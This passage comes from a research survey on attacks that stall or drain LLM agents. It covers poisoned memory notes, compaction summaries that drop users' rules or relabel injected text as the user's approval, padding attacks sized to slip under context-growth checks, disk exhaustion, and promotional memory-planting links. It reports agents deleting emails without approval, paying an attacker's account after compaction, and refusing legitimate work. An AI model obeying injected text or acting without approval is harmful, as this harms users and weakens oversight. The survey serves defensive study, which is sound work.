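*MemoryDojo* has the most direct figures. After the poisoning, agents using three of the five memory systems got worse at answering questions about harmless earlier conversations. In some systems, agents also completed fewer tasks with the tuned hostile text than with the plain hostile text. The completion rate fell from 69% to 54% for Letta and from 72% to 61% for A-MEM, but rose from 66% to 74% for Memora. Because both versions were hostile, these completion rates don't show how many fewer tasks agents completed than they would have with a clean memory.

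The write rates probably carry over reasonably well to a note that tells an agent to refuse. Pulipaka and colleagues found that operational sabotage was among the easiest kinds of goal to plant, while data theft was among the harder ones. Retrieval rates should carry over even better, because retrieval depends mostly on the note's subject.

The rate at which agents act on the note, $u$, is much less certain. Most steering notes let the agent follow them and still do what the user asked. In Leong's follow-up, every run that sent an email sent it to the proper recipient, and the attacker was at most an additional recipient. Pulipaka and colleagues likewise think that false memories work best when the model can use them and still seem to do what the user asked. A note that tells the agent to refuse is in open conflict with the user's request, so $u$ could be much lower. But refusing requires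 no tool or permission to send anything, and the ChatGPT case shows that a model will sometimes comply with such a note.

The two attacks would also differ in how many sessions pass before the user notices. A user who gets a maintenance notice in reply to every question will see a problem in the first session, even if they misread the cause, while a secret copy of each email might go unseen for months. Repeated chances to act across sessions therefore help a steering attack more than a complete shutdown. They would also matter for a note that blocks only one kind of task, or for an agent that works unattended, like the one on Wikipedia.

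## Experiments on summaries that replace the conversation

A compaction summary replaces the conversation, so it takes effect immediately, whereas a note in long-term memory takes effect only in a later session. Experiments show that compaction can drop a user's rules, keep an attacker's text, and attribute that text to the user. They mostly measure whether the agent then breaks a rule or acts for the attacker, and rarely whether it stops working.

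### How one summary leads to the next

Most harnesses compact when the conversation fills 90% to 95% of the context window, the most text the model can read in one call. The process usually runs as follows:

1. The harness adds a message that asks the model for a handoff summary. Codex CLI's version, reprinted in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), asks for progress, decisions, constraints, user preferences and next steps.
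2. The model reads the conversation and writes the summary.
3. The harness builds a new context from the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the summary, often with a few recent messages. In the experiments in *RECAP* (2026), it keeps the original task, the new summary, and the agent's last action with its result.
4. Work continues, and new messages collect after the summary until the context fills up again.

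At the next compaction, the model reads the old summary and the messages since then. If $S_k$ is the summary after compaction number $k$ and $H_k$ is the set of messages added since the previous one, then

$$S_k=C(S_{k-1},H_k)$$

where $C$ is the compaction step. A fact missing from $S_{k-1}$ can return only through $H_k$, for example because the agent reopened a file.

A harness could avoid this by summarising the saved transcript from scratch for every request, but that would be too slow and expensive. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Claude Fable 5 would take about 26 minutes to condense 800,000 tokens into 100,000, at a cost of about $13.

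Like the prompts that Dash and colleagues described, the instructions in Codex and *RECAP* don't tell the model to record who supplied each fact. Claude Code inserts the summary as a message from the user, as does Codex when it compacts locally. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, found this in all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded. Codex adds a note that another model wrote the summary, but the note doesn't distinguish the user's words from text that came from a web page.

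### What a short summary cannot keep

Tirmazi and colleagues treat compaction as a game. The agent holds a set of facts and writes a summary of at most $B$ bits. It then receives a question and has to answer it from the summary alone. They prove that the smallest workable $B$, for a given error rate, equals the length of the shortest message that would let a receiver answer a question the sender didn't know in advance. Computer scientists call this length one-way communication complexity and have worked it out for many kinds of question.

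One example is an agent that has listed the $N$ software packages a project uses, out of $U$ possible packages. The user may later ask whether any particular package is on the list. Two different lists can't share a summary, because some package is on one list and not the other, and the agent would give the same answer for both. A summary that always gives the right answer therefore needs at least

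$$\log_2\binom{U}{N}\ge N\log_2\frac{U}{N}$$

bits. For 1,000 packages with 64-bit names, that is about 54,000 bits, compared with 64,000 for simply copying the list. A much shorter summary must lead to some wrong answers, whichever model writes it.

The proof assumes that the agent can't look anything up, so the limit doesn't apply to an agent that can reopen the package file. The proof also covers only one compaction and only questions chosen without seeing the summary. An attacker who had read the summary could ask about what it leaves out.

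Real summaries can fall far short of the theoretical best. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that the only questions would be whether an item was on the list. Answers based on the summary were barely better than guesses. A Bloom filter (a compact data structure for such questions) of the same size made far fewer errors.

This theory explains why summaries lose long lists, but not why they lose short rules. A rule like "Ask before deleting anything" fits in almost any summary, so when it is missing, the cause is how the model selects what to keep.

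### One example of three failures

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space but to leave the folder with the agent's settings alone. While working, the agent reads a supplier's document containing a false claim that all cleanup has been halted. Compaction could then go wrong in three ways.

| Failure | What the summary contains | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| A rule is missing | An order to delete large folders, without the exception | The agent deletes its settings and can't restart |
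| Hostile text survives | A note that the supplier's document reports a halt | The agent may stop, but can see the source and ask the user |
| The source is missing | A note that the user has halted cleanup | The agent refuses to continue and sees no reason to ask |

A missing fact can also stall the task. If the summary omits that a backup has finished, the agent may run it again, and perhaps again after the next compaction. Omitting the source of a claim can cause damage as well as delay. For instance, if a document falsely claims that the user approved deleting the settings folder and the summary doesn't attribute the claim to the document, the agent could treat the approval as real and delete the folder.

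### Rules that disappear

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule early in a session, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. After many turns of ordinary work, the agents were then asked to do something that would break the rule. The experiment used nine tasks, seven models and 1,323 runs across several conditions, and a program checked each final tool call for the forbidden action.

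No model broke a rule while the full conversation was in context. After one compaction, the average violation rate was 30%. The rate reached 59% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5 but stayed at zero for GLM-5.1. Agents that had never received the rule took the forbidden action 47% of the time.

Agents seem to break rules because the summary leaves them out. On five of the models, agents broke none of the rules that the summary kept (90 runs), but broke 38% of those it omitted (315 runs). Swapping summaries between models supports this, and shows that an agent that usually follows its rules can break them when another model writes its summary. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's.

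Violations rose most for company-specific rules, by 50 percentage points, and by only 6 points for actions that models tend to refuse anyway. This second group includes the task closest to self-inflicted damage, deleting data from a live database, where the violation rate rose by 14 points. The tools were simulated, so no agent lost anything it needed.

Chen used very short summaries. Tightening the limit from 300 words to 15 raised violations from 7% to 28%, so 30% probably overestimates the violation rate for a harness that allows long summaries. But long sessions raise the rate because the harness compacts them repeatedly, and it reached 78% after four rounds of compaction.

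Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested an email task after a reported incident in which an agent deleted a user's email. Their agent, which ran on GPT-OSS-120B, was instructed to suggest emails to delete but wait for permission. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. The instruction was missing from the summary in 28 of those 30.

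Across a larger set of tests, Wang and colleagues found that only 17% of such instructions survived. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that 81% survived in 44 real coding sessions. The lower figure comes mostly from open-weight models and includes two shortening methods that don't write summaries and kept almost nothing. Many of the conversations in Wang's tests were also stitched together from unrelated material. The higher figure is a better guide to ordinary coding work, but survival varied by the kind of instruction. Summaries lost 6% of the requirements for what to build and 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone.

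An attacker can also try to make the summariser drop a rule by planting text in a tool result. With Chen's standard version of this attack, the violation rate was 28%, no higher than with ordinary compaction. When Chen picked the most effective wording for each of three models, the rate rose to between 65% and 100%. Much of that came from the long document containing the wording, which produced rates of 40% to 85% even without any instruction to the summariser.

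The simplest remedy is to keep the rule out of the summary and have the harness restore it word for word after every compaction. In Chen's tests, this eliminated violations and added about 47 tokens, but violations rose to 17% when a message impersonated the operator and withdrew the rule. Restating the rule was less effective in the email experiment, where it reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13. The summary in that experiment could describe the task as deleting emails, and the reminder did not change that description.

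### How a stranger's text becomes the user's

*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) compares how nine open-source coding harnesses prepare a conversation for summarising. Five of them (pi, opencode, Cline, Aider and OpenHands) join the messages into one block of text and mark who wrote each one with a text label. They don't check for imitation labels inside files or web pages, so part of a stranger's document can pass for a message from the user. The other four (Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue) keep the speaker's role in a separate field that a document can't change.

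Dabirsiaghi planted a false claim that the user had approved a command. The summary recorded this as the user's own approval in 87% to 100% of trials in the five harnesses that use typed labels, and in no trials in the other four. Most of the effect came from the forged label attached to the claim. With pi's summarising prompt, the rate fell from 87% to 6% when the same words appeared without the label. Developers can fix this particular fault by neutralising forged labels before the model reads the text.

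Agents don't always act on a false approval in the summary. They ran the planted command in all five trials when the conversation was about 26,000 tokens long, but in only two of five when it was about 263,000. A genuine approval gave the same results at both lengths, so the drop probably reflects general caution about the command.

These trials used the harnesses' summarising prompts and code with a simple test agent. Dabirsiaghi also ran the complete pi program, where the attack succeeded in three of six sessions with the forged passage and none of five without it. In those three sessions, the agent refused the command before compaction and ran it afterwards. In another experiment, a detailed refusal by the agent was added to the conversation. The summary usually kept the refusal, and the attack worked in only one of 40 runs.

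In the test closest to a stalled task, Dabirsiaghi planted a rule that a certain file was off limits, then gave the agent a job that required editing that file. The agent's plan avoided the file 92% of the time when the rule came from a tool result, 98% when the user had stated it, and 6% when there was no such rule. Dabirsiaghi scored the plans without running them, but an agent that followed a plan to avoid the file would leave out work the user needed.

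### Instructions and data

Summarisers can be quite good at spotting hostile instructions. Fei and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 with the summarising prompts from Claude Code and Codex. When a summary kept the attacker's account number or address from an injected instruction, it marked the instruction as suspect in 219 of 220 cases. When the attacker wrote the same details as ordinary data, such as an account number in a landlord's notice, the summaries mostly left them unmarked.

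The main experiment used Progent, a defence that reads the user's request and lists the tool calls the agent may make. It takes the request from the latest user message, which is the summary after compaction. Progent normally writes its list once per session, but Fei and colleagues had it write a new one for each request. With a fixed list, the agent completed only 7 of the 60 tasks that came second in a session, compared with 41 when Progent wrote a new list for each request.

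In one test, the user asked what a document meant and then, after compaction, asked the agent to act on it. Progent's new permission list included the attacker's account or address in 55 of 80 cases when the document presented it as data, and in 9 of 79 when the document gave an instruction. These figures count permissions rather than completed attacks. Some of the 55 are less surprising because the user had asked the agent to follow the document.

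In a stricter test that removed that excuse, the user gave the landlord's correct account number, the notice gave a different one, and the user later asked the agent to pay the rent. When GPT-4o wrote the permissions from the summary, they allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, while permissions based on the user's own words never allowed it. In a follow-up, the agent paid the attacker in 33 of 80 sessions.

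Fei and colleagues prove that better wording can't fully solve this. Let $p_L$ be the chance that a system allows a payment when a legitimate sender wrote the notice, and $p_A$ the chance when an attacker did. If the system sees only text, with no reliable record of who wrote it, then

$$p_L-p_A\le \mathrm{TV}(P_L,P_A)$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between legitimate and forged text. The distance is 0 if the two are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. If it is 0.2 and the system accepts 95% of real notices, the system must accept at least 75% of forged ones. The same reasoning should apply to a false notice that a service has closed, which could make an agent stop work even though it contains no instruction.

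Their remedy gives Progent an authenticated copy of the user's messages, while the agent continues to read the summary. No attack succeeded in 40 sessions with this arrangement. But if a message is missing or out of order, Progent blocks all tool calls, so an attacker who can tamper with the stored messages can no longer choose what the agent may do but can still stop it from using tools.

### How often the work stops

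The most relevant evidence on sessions without an attacker comes from Salle and colleagues, who made agents compact the conversation at different points during long research and programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same however early compaction began, even though GPT-5.4 averaged more than a dozen compactions per run at the earliest setting. With earlier compaction, GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing research papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38.

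Salle and colleagues attribute the steady scores to the files on disk, which the agent can reread after it loses the conversation. This protection would fail if an attack had also damaged the files. Their scores cover only runs that produced a valid submission, so a run that stalled completely wouldn't lower them.

Compaction can also fail to produce a summary. Claude Opus 5 refused to summarise the poisoned conversation in 10 of Dabirsiaghi's 18 trials. This blocked the attack, but an agent with a full context and no summary can't continue normally. Dabirsiaghi didn't measure how the refusals affected the user. The refusals support the earlier suspicion that compaction wouldn't have made a conversation containing Anthropic's test string usable again.

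### Does compaction clean a poisoned session?

Compaction removes some hostile text. Fei and colleagues found that 918 of 1,472 summaries from a range of models and prompts omitted the attacker's account number or address. In the earlier MemFlow experiment, a summarising step removed more than a third of the planted preferences. Stronger models may remove less. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, kept the attacker's account number in 19 of 20 live sessions, but recorded it as part of an instruction that the agent had declined.

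A false claim that survives the first compaction tends to survive later ones. Dabirsiaghi compacted 54 poisoned conversations five times in a row, and every false claim in the first summary was still in the last. Legitimate rules did not last as well in the programming tasks that Salle and colleagues studied, where summaries had lost about one of three rules after the first compaction and nearly two by the tenth. These results hint that a false claim can outlast legitimate rules, but the attacker had written the claim to look worth keeping, and long stretches of new work between compactions might have pushed it out of the summary.

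The claim that compaction makes poisoned text persist is therefore stronger for text that reaches the summary, especially when the summary omits its source. An owner who suspects that a session has been poisoned should check the saved transcript, if the harness keeps one, because it may still show which messages came from tools.

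## Records from deployed agents

In each experiment so far, a researcher set up the failure in advance, so the results can't show how often deployed agents fail this way. Public records provide some evidence. Users have reported dozens of runaway bills, which appear to have been accidents, and companies have tried to plant notes in assistants' memories to promote themselves. Neither set of records documents a malicious outage.

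### Runaway bills on GitHub

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, catalogued 63 cases in which an agent spent more than its user intended. Khan searched public GitHub issues, where users and developers report software faults, in 21 projects with at least 1,000 stars (a rough measure of popularity). The search terms included "runaway", "infinite loop" and "budget". Khan kept 110 of the 167 candidates listed in the survey. Besides the 63 confirmed overruns, these are mostly requests for a spending limit or admissions by developers that their software had no working one.

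The most expensive case cost one user of the Danswer project about €2,000, most of the money recorded as lost in the catalogue. Another user spent $235 on Claude Code in four days. Khan could give a cost only where the person reporting the problem had mentioned one.

The most common cause, with 27 of the 110 entries, is a retry loop, in which the agent repeats a step that keeps failing and every attempt costs money. In 22 entries the software failed to show costs properly, and in 13 the context kept growing. In one of those 13, a LangChain user's software put an image into the prompt as text, which brought the input to 254,201 tokens. In another 11 entries, agents handed work to several helpers at once, so each helper could check the budget before the others had recorded their spending.

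These counts are approximate. When a second person sorted the entries by cause, the two sets of labels agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Many of the disputed cases had more than one cause.

Both Claude Code entries describe a loop in compaction, and one cites at least ten similar reports from August to December 2025. The loops ran up bills without any hostile text, even though compaction is supposed to keep long sessions affordable.

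Developers fixed some faults within a day or two of the first report. But Khan labels 55 entries as unfixed bugs and 27 as fixed, and one issue in the smolagents project had been open for more than 13 months. Khan also found no case in which developers caught an overrun before a user had paid for it, though a user whose agent stopped in time would have had little reason to file a report.

Khan acknowledges that the catalogue can't show how common overruns are. It covers only projects that already had a budget setting or a complaint about spending, and it doesn't count the runs that went smoothly. Khan also checked 20 popular agent projects, chosen without first looking for cost complaints, and found likely cases in 12, so overruns are not confined to a few badly built projects. This check was rough because one person judged all the cases, most of them from just the title and first comment.

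### Whether an attacker was involved

Khan describes the overruns as benign and treats deliberate attacks on an agent's budget as a separate threat, so the catalogue contains no confirmed attack. An attack would also be hard to identify from the catalogue, because its labels cover how the cost grew and whether the developers fixed the fault, but not who wrote the text the agent was reading at the time.

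A user whose agent looped because of a hostile web page might well report the loop as an ordinary bug, and a user who suspected an attack might contact the developers privately. Small attacks would probably go unreported, since an attack with LoopTrap's average effect might add only a few cents to the bill.

### Flaws in popular open-source agents

Reports of past failures also can't show how these agents would respond to a deliberate attack. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agents that run as web services. In 16 of them, they found a total of 36 previously unknown flaws that let a user exhaust the agent's memory or disk space. Fifteen of the flaws, all in AutoGPT, AgentScope and SuperAGI, have received numbers in CVE, the public register of software vulnerabilities.

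The program AgentDoS first searches an agent's source code for places where the agent stores data. It also works out when the agent frees that space, because the timing determines how an attacker has to proceed. A language model then writes ordinary-sounding requests that should reach those places, such as a request to download a file, and revises the ones that use the most space. If the agent stops responding, AgentDoS reports a flaw.

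| When the agent frees the space | How an attacker can use it up | Share of suspect code locations |
|---|---|---|
| After one reply | A single huge request | 77.3% |
| When the session ends | Many requests in one session | 14.1% |
| Never | Many requests over any number of sessions | 8.6% |

One of the agents limited each download to 30 seconds, or about 300 MB, and capped the number of turns in a session. But it never deleted the files, so an attacker could keep opening new sessions and downloading more. About 34 downloads would fill a 10 GB disk, the size Luo and colleagues gave to agents with no stated minimum.

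Like a poisoned memory, this damage outlasts the conversation, because a new session starts with the same full disk. Luo and colleagues point out that an attacker can also avoid blame by filling the disk almost to its limit and then leaving. The next ordinary request disables the agent, and the user who sent it appears to be the cause.

The attacker in these tests can send requests directly to the agent. Someone who controls only a web page or an email would first have to get the agent to obey the text, which the researchers didn't test. They also gave each agent the minimum hardware it needed, so a better-equipped server would take longer to fill. All the tests ran on local copies, so the 36 flaws are weaknesses an attacker could use, not actual incidents.

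The agents may have more flaws than AgentDoS found. The program identified about 2,000 suspect locations in their code. Luo and colleagues checked 103 of those it had not reported as vulnerable and found two real flaws. If the rest contained flaws at the same rate, AgentDoS would have missed about 40, more than it found, though two cases are too few for a reliable estimate. Still, their reported detection rate of 94.7% is probably too high, because it counts only the two misses in the sample.

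AutoGPT's developers have since limited each download to 100 MB and each task's folder to 1 GB, and the software now deletes the folder when the task ends. Other developers told the researchers that such limits are hard to set. An agent reviewing scientific literature may need to download many papers, and its developers can't predict which files it will need again.

### Tool servers without safeguards

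Zhang and colleagues, who measured the cost of malicious tools in their DoW-Bench experiments, also searched public code for protections against such tools. They collected repositories for MCP servers, which supply tools to agents, and for the software that carries messages between servers and agents. They had 3,830 repositories after excluding those without usable source code.

They looked for four kinds of safeguard: limits on tokens or context, request rate, steps or tool calls, and spending. Only 71 repositories, or 1.9%, contained any of them. Of those, 67 had one kind and four had two or three.

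An agent's harness could enforce strict limits on steps and cost even if none of its tool servers do, so it doesn't follow that 98% of agents have no protection. A tool server handles only the requests that reach it, and can't determine how often the harness will send its result back to the model or what the provider will charge for that. Zhang and colleagues argue that the harness should control spending, because only the harness has information about the task, the budget and whether another call is about to happen. The agent's operator may also have set a spending cap on the provider account, which wouldn't appear in any repository.

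The search could also miss safeguards in the servers because it matched patterns in the text of the code and skipped outside libraries. It would not count a limit that had an unusual name or came from a library. Zhang and colleagues checked a sample by hand, and the results supported their classifications.

The scan does show that a harness can't rely on tool servers to keep their results short. Khan's catalogue is much smaller but gives more direct evidence about harnesses themselves. Twelve of its entries, from six projects, concern a spending limit that was missing or didn't work properly. In one entry, an example in the documentation for Pydantic AI, a toolkit for building agents, failed because it exceeded the toolkit's default token limit. A limit can stop legitimate work if the developer sets it too low.

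### Sessions blocked by accident

Security researchers abandoned whole Claude Code sessions in April 2026 because of refusals, PiunikaWeb reported. Something in their own work had caused the refusals, rather than an attacker. One news report isn't enough to tell how often this happens, but the vendor's documentation describes several related faults.

According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code errors, Claude Code retries many failed requests up to ten times, with growing delays. This helps when a server is overloaded, because the same request may succeed a minute later, but not when the request itself is at fault. Before version 2.1.218, for example, Claude Code could keep resending a request that was too long for the model until it ran out of retries. It now tries to leave less room for the reply, and if that isn't enough, it stops retrying and compacts the conversation.

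Claude Code retries fewer times when the content causes the error. If a filter blocks the model's output before the response has properly begun, Claude Code resends the request once and then shows an error. If a company's own policy check rejects a request, Claude Code doesn't resend it, even to a different model. Before version 2.1.239, it could resend the request before telling the user about the rejection. Retrying less saves time and money but doesn't unblock the session.

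A harness can't always distinguish an accident from an attack. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to analyse malware, and the contents trigger a classifier. The malware may just contain dangerous-looking code, or its author may have added a passage about weapons to stop the analysis, as one spyware author apparently did. Either way, the researcher would see the same refusal and need the same fix.

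Vendors can make some attacks harder by fixing ordinary bugs. For example, overlong tool names had blocked Claude Code sessions with no attacker involved, so Anthropic made Claude Code shorten them. A web page that got the model to use an overlong name could presumably have blocked a session in the same way, and the fix would stop that too.

Once a researcher has removed an accidental trigger, the session should work until something similar turns up. But an attacker can put the text back, or leave it somewhere the agent visits regularly, which is why the agent on Wikipedia needed a filter as well as a cleared history.

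### Companies that plant memories

Companies are already trying to change what users' AI assistants remember. Microsoft (2026) reported 50 different prompts from 31 companies that were meant to plant promotional notes in assistants' memory. Its security researchers found the prompts over 60 days in links in email traffic. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law, and one sold security products.

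The companies typically put the prompt behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opens the user's assistant with a message already filled in. The message contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Some companies also supplied whole paragraphs of advertising copy for the assistant to store. Free software for building these buttons is available, so adding one to a website takes little technical skill.

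The text in the link reaches the model as the user's own message, whereas a hostile passage in a document arrives as outside material, which a careful model may distrust. Most of the memory experiments had to overcome this difficulty. A defence that keeps an authenticated copy of the user's messages, like the one Fei and colleagues added to Progent, would presumably accept the link's text as genuine. The user could notice the attack, since the link's address contains the full prompt.

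Microsoft counted attempts, but doesn't say how many users clicked the links or how many assistants saved the notes. It reports that results varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour previously reported in its own Copilot no longer occurred. The 50 prompts are therefore good evidence that companies want to manipulate assistants' memory, but weaker evidence that they succeed.

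A vandal could use the same kind of link to plant a note like the ChatGPT maintenance notice, though an assistant might be less likely to act on it. A company profits when an assistant recommends it and the user suspects nothing, but gains little from disabling the assistant. A competitor of the assistant's maker, or someone with a grudge against a particular user, might want to disable it.

Microsoft also published searches that organisations can run on their own email and chat messages. These look for links to AI assistants in which the prompt contains words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". A note meant to disable an assistant would probably contain "remember", so the searches could find it. They would miss a prompt that made the same request without using any of the listed words.

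### Deliberate outages

The clearest case of someone deliberately stopping a working agent is still the one on Wikipedia, which many people would not call malicious. The destructive prompt in Amazon Q could more reasonably be called malicious, but it never took effect.

Khan looked for unexpected bills and Microsoft looked for hidden advertising, so both could have missed an attack that caused an outage but produced neither.

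## Tests of limits on steps, context and spending

Until recently, research on defending agents against hostile text paid little attention to keeping them running. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 papers on defences against prompt injection, collected up to 20 October 2025. All 41 defences protected integrity and 17 also protected confidentiality, but none protected availability. The team searched for work on prompt injection, so they would have missed ordinary spending limits. They also found that defending integrity can reduce availability. Of the eight defences they tested, some raised costs to as much as three times the normal level, and others refused so readily that the agent became useless for complex tasks.

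In later tests, limits on an agent's steps, context and spending stopped most runaway bills. But they also stopped some legitimate work, and an attacker can exploit that.

### Why the harness has to set the limit

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five frontier agents estimate at each step how much more budget they would need, and warn the user if they were unlikely to finish. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept using their budget on tasks that were likely to fail. Skill at the tasks correlated only weakly with skill at these estimates (about 0.35).

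Some programs still rely on the model to end the run. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) gives an example of one that adds each web search to the conversation and calls the model again for as long as the model requests another search. If a hostile page kept the model searching, the program would keep running.

Khan tested several kinds of limit on a retry loop with a spending target of $0.0054. Limits on steps or turns did badly, with overspending as high as 1,395% of the target, because they count calls regardless of price. Tools that add up the cost after each call let through one call too many. Khan's own software reserves a cautious estimate of the cost before each call and blocks any call that doesn't fit the budget. It never overspent, but with Claude Haiku 4.5 it blocked even the first call, so the agent did nothing.

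A four-line counter using the same estimates worked equally well for a single agent. When several helper agents shared a budget, a carelessly written version of the counter overspent in all 30 runs, while a version that made the helpers take turns never overspent. Reserving money in advance is less reliable for models that reason before answering, because some providers bill for hidden reasoning beyond the harness's output limit.

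### Four checks before each call

Zhang and colleagues measured attacks with DoW-Bench and also built four checks for the harness to run before each new call to the model. If the session fails any check, the harness makes no further calls. The harness needs these checks because few public tool servers have their own limits.

| What the check limits | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
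| Total context, in tokens per session / per turn | 20,000 / 8,000 | 50,000 / 20,000 | 200,000 / 100,000 |
| Growth in context since the last call | 5,000 tokens, or 2 times the first input | 10,000 tokens, or 3 times the first input | 50,000 tokens, or 10 times the first input |
| Tool use: turns in a row / calls per turn / calls in total | 3 / 2 / 10 | 5 / 3 / 15 | 10 / 5 / 30 |
| Cumulative cost | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

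The growth check compares each input with the one before. If $p_t$ is the number of input tokens on call $t$ and $\Delta p_t=p_t-p_{t-1}$, the harness stops the session when

$$(\Delta p_t>\tau_{\text{abs}})\ \lor\ \left(\frac{\Delta p_t}{p_1}>\theta_r\ \land\ \Delta p_t>\tau_{\min}\right)$$

In the moderate setting, $\tau_{\text{abs}}$ is 10,000 tokens and $\theta_r$ is 3. The minimum $\tau_{\min}$ is 2,000 tokens in every setting, which prevents false alarms over small increases.

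Suppose a session starts with an input of 1,000 tokens, and a tool result raises the next input to 4,500. The increase of 3,500 tokens is under 10,000, but it is above the minimum and 3.5 times the first input, so the harness stops the session. If the first input had been 5,000 tokens, the same increase would have been 0.7 times that input, and the harness would not have stopped the session.

The ratio therefore matters only for agents with short starting prompts. Once the first input exceeds about 3,300 tokens, three times that input is more than 10,000, and the absolute limit always applies first. An ordinary OpenClaw request is far larger than 3,300 tokens, so an attacker could add almost 10,000 tokens per call without triggering the growth check. The other three checks would have to stop such an attack.

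### Recorded attacks and harmless work

Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded multi-turn attacks, and the checks stopped all of them in all three settings. The replays made no new model calls, so neither the agent nor the attacker could react to the checks. Even when a check stops an attack, the victim still pays for the calls made before that point.

Of the four checks, the growth check limited spending the most. The comparison used one recording of each of the six attack types. For five of them, removing the growth check raised the cost before the session stopped by 4.2 to 14.7 times. The simplest padding attack, for example, cost 2.2 cents with all four checks and 15.1 cents without the growth check. Removing any other single check made no difference in these recordings.

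The researchers also built attacks that used knowledge of the limits, including one that added 9,999 tokens per turn. The other checks caught those that stayed under the growth limit, and the most expensive attack cost $0.105. An attacker can still waste about ten cents per session, or about $100 a day for a service that handles a thousand sessions a day. At the same volume, the costliest unprotected attack in DoW-Bench would cost $3,400 a day.

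In live sessions, the checks stopped 23 of 25 attacks, and the provider rejected the other two because the requests were too large. The calculations took a few microseconds.

The moderate growth check raised a false alarm in 2 of 1,050 harmless runs, both of which had very short first inputs. This low rate comes from short sessions that averaged about three turns. The moderate limit on tool use stopped all 60 harmless workflows of 8 to 12 steps at the sixth turn.

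Zhang and colleagues then changed that check so that a long series of tool calls counted against the agent only if the context was also growing abnormally. The new version stopped none of the 60 workflows, and the four checks together still stopped all 41 attacks. The cost check interrupted 7 of the workflows. The team tested the change on the same workflows it had used to design it, so new ones would be a fairer test.

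### Keeping, deleting or compressing old results

Resending an old tool result costs money each time, so the harness can also save money by sending less of it. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of handling old results on 12 tasks, with one model from Groq and one from Mistral. The first method kept everything. The second kept only the newest result and replaced each older one with a short note of where it came from. The third compressed the older results into lists of facts, which the harness extracted using fixed rules rather than a model.

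When each new result repeated the important facts from earlier ones, keeping everything cost 21% to 36% more on average than deleting or compressing. In a second version of the tasks, each result contained a different fact that the agent would need later. Deletion then succeeded in 2 of 12 tasks with each provider, compression in 10 with one provider and 11 with the other, and keeping everything in at least 10 with each.

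Fixed rules have an advantage over the model-written summaries that most harnesses use for compaction, because hostile text can't change their criteria for what to keep. But the rules must identify the important facts, which is presumably easier in a designed experiment than in open-ended work. The trial also didn't include an attacker who disguised padding as facts worth keeping.

Deletion may work better for programming. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) found that hiding old tool results was the cheapest method in four of five setups on software engineering tasks, partly because it avoids the extra model call that a summary requires. Much of the difference is probably because coding agents can usually reopen their files, as they did after compaction.

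### How a cap interrupts the task

Suppose a task needs $L$ dollars of legitimate work, an attacker adds $A$ dollars of waste, and the harness stops spending at $B$. The agent can finish only if

$$L+A\le B$$

A spending cap limits the bill, but an attacker can stop the task by wasting more than the gap between the cap and the cost of honest work. With $L=\$0.08$ and $B=\$0.10$, that gap is two cents. Raising the cap to $0.50 widens it to 42 cents, but the owner may then lose up to 42 cents to an attack that doesn't stop the task.

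Step limits have the same problem. The tailored attacks by Xu and colleagues more than tripled the average length of a run, so a limit of twice the usual length would cut off a typical attacked run, even if it would eventually have reached the right answer.

Hard tasks run into fixed limits even without an attacker. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) therefore recommends budgets that adjust to the difficulty of the task. It also warns that researchers have mostly tested such budgets for saving money, so how well they resist an attacker who adapts to them is largely unknown. For example, an attacker could try to make an easy task look difficult to get a larger budget.

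Zhang and colleagues tried basing the budget on progress instead. They gave Mistral Small 4 24 workflows, each with ten milestones, and switched off every check except the cost check. One version had a fixed cap of $0.10. The other started with the same cap but raised it to $0.13 after seven milestones and $0.16 after all ten. The harness verified each milestone itself and ignored claims of progress from the model or a tool.

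The agent completed 13 of 24 workflows under the fixed cap, which interrupted nine. It completed 22 with the progress-based budget, which interrupted none. Tool failures accounted for the other two in each group.

The progress-based budget also allowed more spending, with sessions averaging 11.3 cents, compared with 9.9 cents under the fixed cap. The researchers didn't test a fixed cap of 16 cents, which would presumably have let the same harmless workflows finish. Checking progress should help most when an attack keeps an agent busy without advancing its task, since the budget would then stay at 10 cents, but this trial contained no attacks. A malicious tool might also gain access to the larger budget by letting the agent reach its milestones while padding every result.

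The fixed cap's results also depended on the order of the runs. Under that cap, 4 of 12 workflows finished when they ran first, but 9 of 12 finished when they ran second, after the provider's cache had probably made the repeated text cheaper. Under the progress-based budget, 11 of 12 finished in either order. The trial is decent evidence that a tight fixed cap interrupts useful work, but it used only one model and its results were sensitive to caching, so it is weak evidence of how much checking progress helps.

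### Bounded Autonomy

A more elaborate system combines verified progress with a reserve for recovering from interruptions. In the design by Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, the harness handles a task as follows:

1. It loads a fixed map of subtasks, which the agent can't change. Each subtask has a list of permitted tools and a condition for completion.
2. It gives each subtask a single token budget, based on harmless runs of similar tasks. Retrying or renaming the subtask doesn't earn a new one.
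3. Before each model call, it reserves enough tokens for the whole input and the longest permitted reply. It returns the unused part afterwards.
4. It checks completion against the business's own records, such as an order database, and only then unlocks the next subtask.
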